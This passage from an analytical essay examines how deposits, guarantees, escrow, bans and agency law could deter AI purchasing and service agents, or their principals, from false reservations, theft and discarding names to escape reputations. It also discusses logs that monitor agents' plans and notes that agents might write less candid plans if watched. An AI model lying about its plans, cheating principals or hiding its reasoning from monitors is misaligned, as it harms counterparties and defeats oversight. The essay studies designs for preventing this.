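With a *β* of 0.95, the cost must stay below 5% of the deposit per period. At 2.5%, a deposit of 240 costs 6 per period and 120 over the agent's future, half of what the agent would lose by cheating. At 7.5%, it costs 18 per period and 360 over the agent's future, which is more than the agent would lose by cheating, so a larger stake can make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to cheat.

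A stronger temptation to cheat doesn't necessarily change what the agent does. Gatta and colleagues derive their condition for the limiting case in which a single job barely affects a reputation. They prove that in this case, raising the stake never makes cheating profitable for an agent that would otherwise have stayed honest, as long as its fees exceed the cost of its stake. They leave open what happens when the stake costs more than the agent earns in fees.

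In one set of values from their simulations, an agent can steal 70% of the value it handles or earn a 6% fee on it. Money loses a tenth of its value with each period of waiting, and locking up a stake costs 3% of the stake per period. Starting again costs 5% of the largest amount of business an agent can attract. Their formulas imply that an agent with no stake gains more by stealing once it handles more than about 45% of that largest amount. A stake of 10% of the value it handles is enough to prevent this at any size. If the largest agent cared only about the current period, it would need a stake of about 61%, so the prospect of future fees provides most of the deterrent.

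Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. Locking up money makes each additional customer less profitable, which gives the agent less reason to invest in a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They also suggest paying the agent a return on its stake or accepting assets that have few other uses.

A capacity provider is well placed to pay such a return. A deposit of 6 per unit equals the provider's cost of building the unit, so it could build with the buyer's money and pay interest on it. The buyer would then have to trust the provider to give the money back.

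### Names that an operator can discard

Some wrongdoers have money but never end up in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem and distinguish it from defendants who can't pay. Software agents can easily pose both problems, because an operator can empty an agent's account and then abandon its name.

An agent can escape punishments that depend on its record by changing its name. The fear of never being believed again kept a monthly buyer honest if it expected at least ten more months of business. But if the buyer can return under another name and the provider believes newcomers, the buyer can gain 120 from the same lie every month. To prevent this, the provider has to distrust newcomers, which puts honest ones at a disadvantage. A deposit doesn't depend on a record, so it works from the first day.

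Double booking is also easier when new accounts are easy to open. A low buyer's agent can open two accounts with one provider and reserve 40 units through each, unless the provider requires deposits starting with the first unit.

Gatta and colleagues show that a good reputation can make an agent less safe to deal with, because customers entrust more to a well-regarded agent, which gives it more to steal. In the example above, only the agents with the most business found stealing worthwhile.

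They also find that forcing an agent to start again under a new name usually deters cheating better than a bad review. An agent that keeps its name after cheating still attracts customers with its long track record, whereas one that has to start again loses both its score and its history. New names therefore do the most harm where customers trust newcomers quickly. They also let one operator run many agents that rate each other, which the model leaves out.

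### Whose loss the agent responds to

So far, the agent has behaved as if it cared about losing money. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that AI agents do not value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them. It quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." A purchasing agent instructed only to secure capacity might ignore the deposit.

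Operators could design agents to care about their own money, but Kolt warns that this would create a conflict of interest. Suppose an agent risks its own deposit to reserve capacity for a high buyer whose need falls short one time in ten. The agent would lose 24 on average while its principal would receive the whole gain of 216, so an agent that looked after its own money would never make the reservation.

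Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A larger deposit does not stop an agent from forgetting to place the final order.

Companies don't feel the loss of money either, but a fine can influence a company because its owners and managers do. The loss of a deposit similarly has to fall on people who mind losing it and can change how the agent behaves. Kolt proposes placing liability on those who could have prevented the harm and have the resources to compensate for it. Shavell applies much the same test to third parties, whose liability reduces risk to the extent that they have assets of their own at stake and can control whoever causes the harm.

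### Who can stand behind an agent

Several parties could pledge something on an agent's behalf:

| What backs the announcement | Who loses if the agent breaks its word | Who has reason to supervise |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's deposit | The principal, immediately | The principal |
| The principal's liability | The principal, if the provider can find it and collect | The principal, up to the value of its assets |
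| A guarantee or insurance | The guarantor, unless it recovers the money | The guarantor, and the principal if its premium depends on its conduct |
| Earnings held in escrow | Whoever would have received them, often the operator | The operator |
| Prepaid computing credits | Whoever paid for them | The customer that holds them |
| Access to the provider or market | The principal, if it can't return under another name | A principal that needs continued access |

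The most direct solution is for the principal to put down the deposit itself. The principal knows its project plans, writes the agent's instructions and gains from a false claim. If it has the money, nobody else needs to be involved.

Supervision becomes harder when the agent passes work to other agents. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, is right about 61% of the time. If a high buyer's plan depended on such a chain, it would fail about 39% of the time. At a charge of 6 per idle unit, the buyer would forfeit about 93 on average, compared with 24 if the plan failed 10% of the time.

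Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes that an agent that delegates a task should answer for any breach by the agent it chose. This gives the delegating agent a reason to choose carefully, but only if it or its principal can pay. Baxi would also cap the total penalties on an agent's open contracts to limit how much it can promise. The cap depends on how well the agent performs in audits, such as tests of whether it obeys constraints under pressure, so an agent with no money could still pass.

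A guarantor could help an honest buyer that has only 100 by promising to pay the provider 7 for every idle unit. A high buyer whose need falls short one time in ten costs the guarantor 28 on average, while a lying low buyer costs it 140. If the guarantor can inspect the principal's project plans, it can offer the high buyer a guarantee for a little over 28. The high buyer can afford this, and the extra units bring it 216 on average. The low buyer would have to pay at least 140 for a guarantee, which is more than the 120 it would gain by lying.

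If the guarantor can't tell the buyers apart, it has to charge them all the same price. At any price below 120, low buyers also want the guarantee, and the guarantor loses money on each of them. Above 120, only high buyers want it, but a buyer with 100 can't pay. Splitting the 100 between a fee and a deposit doesn't help, because a low buyer would get the deposit back half the time. So the guarantor's money helps this buyer only if the guarantor also knows which buyers are honest or can control what their agents say.

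Shavell's results on liability insurance follow the same pattern. Compulsory full insurance leads customers to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful each customer is and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't observe this, full insurance removes customers' reason to take any care.

A company that hosts an agent might be a well-informed guarantor. When agents wrote their own announcements in Shi and colleagues' experiments, about 79% of the departures from those announcements were already in the agent's private plan. A host that could read such plans might detect a false claim before vouching for it. But agents might write less candid plans if they or their principals knew the guarantor was reading them.

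Buyers with few assets are unlikely to seek insurance on their own. Shavell notes that someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. For the buyer with 100 that might owe 280, the share is nearly two-thirds. The provider would therefore have to insist on a guarantee before accepting the reservation.

Card companies have begun to take on some of this role. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, and gives those agents payment credentials only after the cardholder has proved their identity. Covering these errors gives American Express a reason to check which agents it registers, but gives the cardholder less reason to supervise them. Extending such cover to lost deposits would be risky because a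 principal could instruct its agent to exaggerate, then blame the lost deposit on an agent error.

An agent that sells services can build up a stake from nothing if a platform withholds the agent's fees. At a fee of 6%, the fees from twelve jobs would exceed the 70% that the agent in the earlier example could steal from one job of the same size. A purchasing agent usually has no fees to withhold, but its principal could leave the agent's gains in the account. A buyer that gains 240 from its first 40 units could use one month's gain to back almost 40 extra units the next month.

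A provider can easily confiscate prepaid computing credits that it issued, because it only has to change its own records. Free trial credits make a poor deposit if a customer can get more by opening a new account. Credits might have an advantage over cash, because an agent that needs computing power to finish its task could treat their loss as an obstacle even if it has no instructions about money. This is a conjecture, and it depends on the agent considering the loss before it announces its plan.

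Finally, a provider can threaten to cut off a buyer that has no money to lose. A month without service would cost a low buyer 240. Its lie is discovered half the time, so a ban of slightly more than a month would outweigh the 120 it gains by lying. The threat fails if the buyer can go to another provider or return under a new name. A ban would also cost the provider 160 a month in lost profit, so the provider may be reluctant to impose one.

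### What the law asks of principals

Unlike a deposit, a claim against the principal depends on the law. Kolt discusses rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on people and organisations that act for others. Under these rules, a principal is liable for an agent's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) if the agent acted within its actual authority or the principal approved the act afterwards. The principal is also liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent, if the harm was foreseeable.

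These rules don't settle who answers for an AI agent's reservation. Under the Restatement, an agent must be an individual, an organisation or another entity that can legally hold rights and owe duties. Kolt therefore offers the rules as a model for AI agents rather than as law that already covers them. The rules also deal with torts, whereas a buyer that reserves 80 units in good faith and takes only 40 has normally broken a contract, not committed a tort. Legal scholars have debated since the 1990s whether software agents can make binding contracts. A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by having the principal sign the terms before the agent makes any reservations.

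Copying the rules too literally could also backfire. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's argument that a principal's liability for an agent's torts depends on how much control the principal has over the agent. Operators could then escape liability by leaving their agents unsupervised. Foreseeability raises a similar difficulty, since AI agents can behave in ways nobody predicted.

Kolt's own test, based on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it, can point to different parties in the computing example. If the principal told its agent to exaggerate, the principal could most easily have prevented the false claim. If the agent never ran on the day the order was due, its operator may have been better placed to prevent the failure. A provider that holds the principal's deposit doesn't need to investigate who could have prevented the harm. The principal can then try to recover the money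 from the operator.

The principal may itself be a company with almost no assets. Shavell notes that liability can extend to its shareholders, including a parent company, through what lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. To avoid depending on a court to do this, a provider can ask the parent company for a guarantee in advance.

### Systems that record and systems that hold money

Most systems in use or under development for AI agents record what an agent is allowed to do or says it will do, but few make anyone lose money if the agent does something else.

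Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopping agent prove that its user has authorised a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Each leads to a signed receipt. If the user will not be present, they first sign open mandates that set limits. The agent can later sign closed mandates for a particular purchase within those limits.

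An open mandate permits the agent to buy but doesn't oblige it to. If a principal authorises up to 80 units, its agent can buy 40, or none, without losing anything. The provider also can't use the mandate to plan ahead, because the agent presents it with the finished purchase and reveals only the limits needed to check that purchase.

The mandates are more useful after something has gone wrong. They can show what the user approved and what the merchant offered, which makes it harder for a principal to deny responsibility. AP2 is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, but the specification does not cover how to resolve disputes or how one agent can pass a mandate to another.

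*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) would make an agent's intention more explicit. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and may never become a standard. Before every action, the agent would have to state its goal, its reasons and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Supervising software would store the statement in a log that reveals tampering, then check whether the action matched the statement. A mismatch would count as a critical audit finding and go to a human.

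The draft calls this check "commitment verification," but an agent that fails it loses nothing. The agent also declares each action in its request to carry it out, which is too late for a provider that needs weeks to build capacity. The supervising software can detect when the agent deviates from its declared action, but it can't verify the agent's stated confidence. An operator can also restrict who may read the log.

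Such a log might still help an honest agent recover its deposit. Shavell finds that limited assets are less of a problem under a negligence rule, where a careful person owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only makes a loss less likely. A platform could apply the same idea by refunding agents that had good grounds for their forecasts, and a record made at the time would be better evidence than an excuse written later. But the record would be the agent's own account of its reasons, and someone would have to judge it, which isn't necessary with fixed deposits or decommitment penalties.

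Gatta and colleagues describe two proposed standards for Ethereum, a public blockchain that can hold and transfer money under programmed rules. The first, ERC-8004, provides registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and outside checks on their work. Each agent gets a lasting identifier, but the registry doesn't necessarily connect it to a verified person or company. An agent that misbehaves can lose its reputation, but its operator can register a new agent.

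The other standard, ERC-8183, provides escrow. A client pays for a job in advance, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent gets the money or the client gets it back. This assures the agent that the client has the money, but an agent that fails loses only a payment it hasn't received yet. A client that only announces a future job has put up nothing. Escrow also depends on an honest evaluator.

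Mittal proposes stakes for a different kind of announcement, an agent's claims about its own abilities. An agent could pledge part of its budget and lose that money if it were confirmed to have given a confident but wrong answer. Independent testers who vouch for an agent could also post a bond, which would go to a harmed customer if repeating the test showed that they had inflated the result. Mittal argues that honest and dishonest agents would behave differently if agents lost more by exaggerating than they gained. The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

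| System | What it records | What someone can lose |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user's permission and the completed purchase | Nothing for a plan that leads to no purchase |
| Sato's intent declaration | The agent's goal and reasons before each action | Nothing, though a human reviews any mismatch |
| ERC-8004 registries | Identity, feedback and outside checks | A reputation that the operator can abandon |
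| ERC-8183 escrow | A funded job and the evaluator's decision | The agent's fee for that job |
| Mittal's proposal | Claims about reliability and the evidence for them | An optional stake by the agent and a bond by the tester |
| Baxi's proposal | Audit results and contract terms | An agreed penalty, up to a cap |

A provider could combine a record with a deposit using existing tools. AP2 does not restrict what a merchant puts in a checkout, so a provider could charge 250 to reserve 40 extra units and credit the money towards the bill for the units the buyer takes. The principal's mandate would prove that the principal had agreed to the terms, and the provider would hold the money before it started building.
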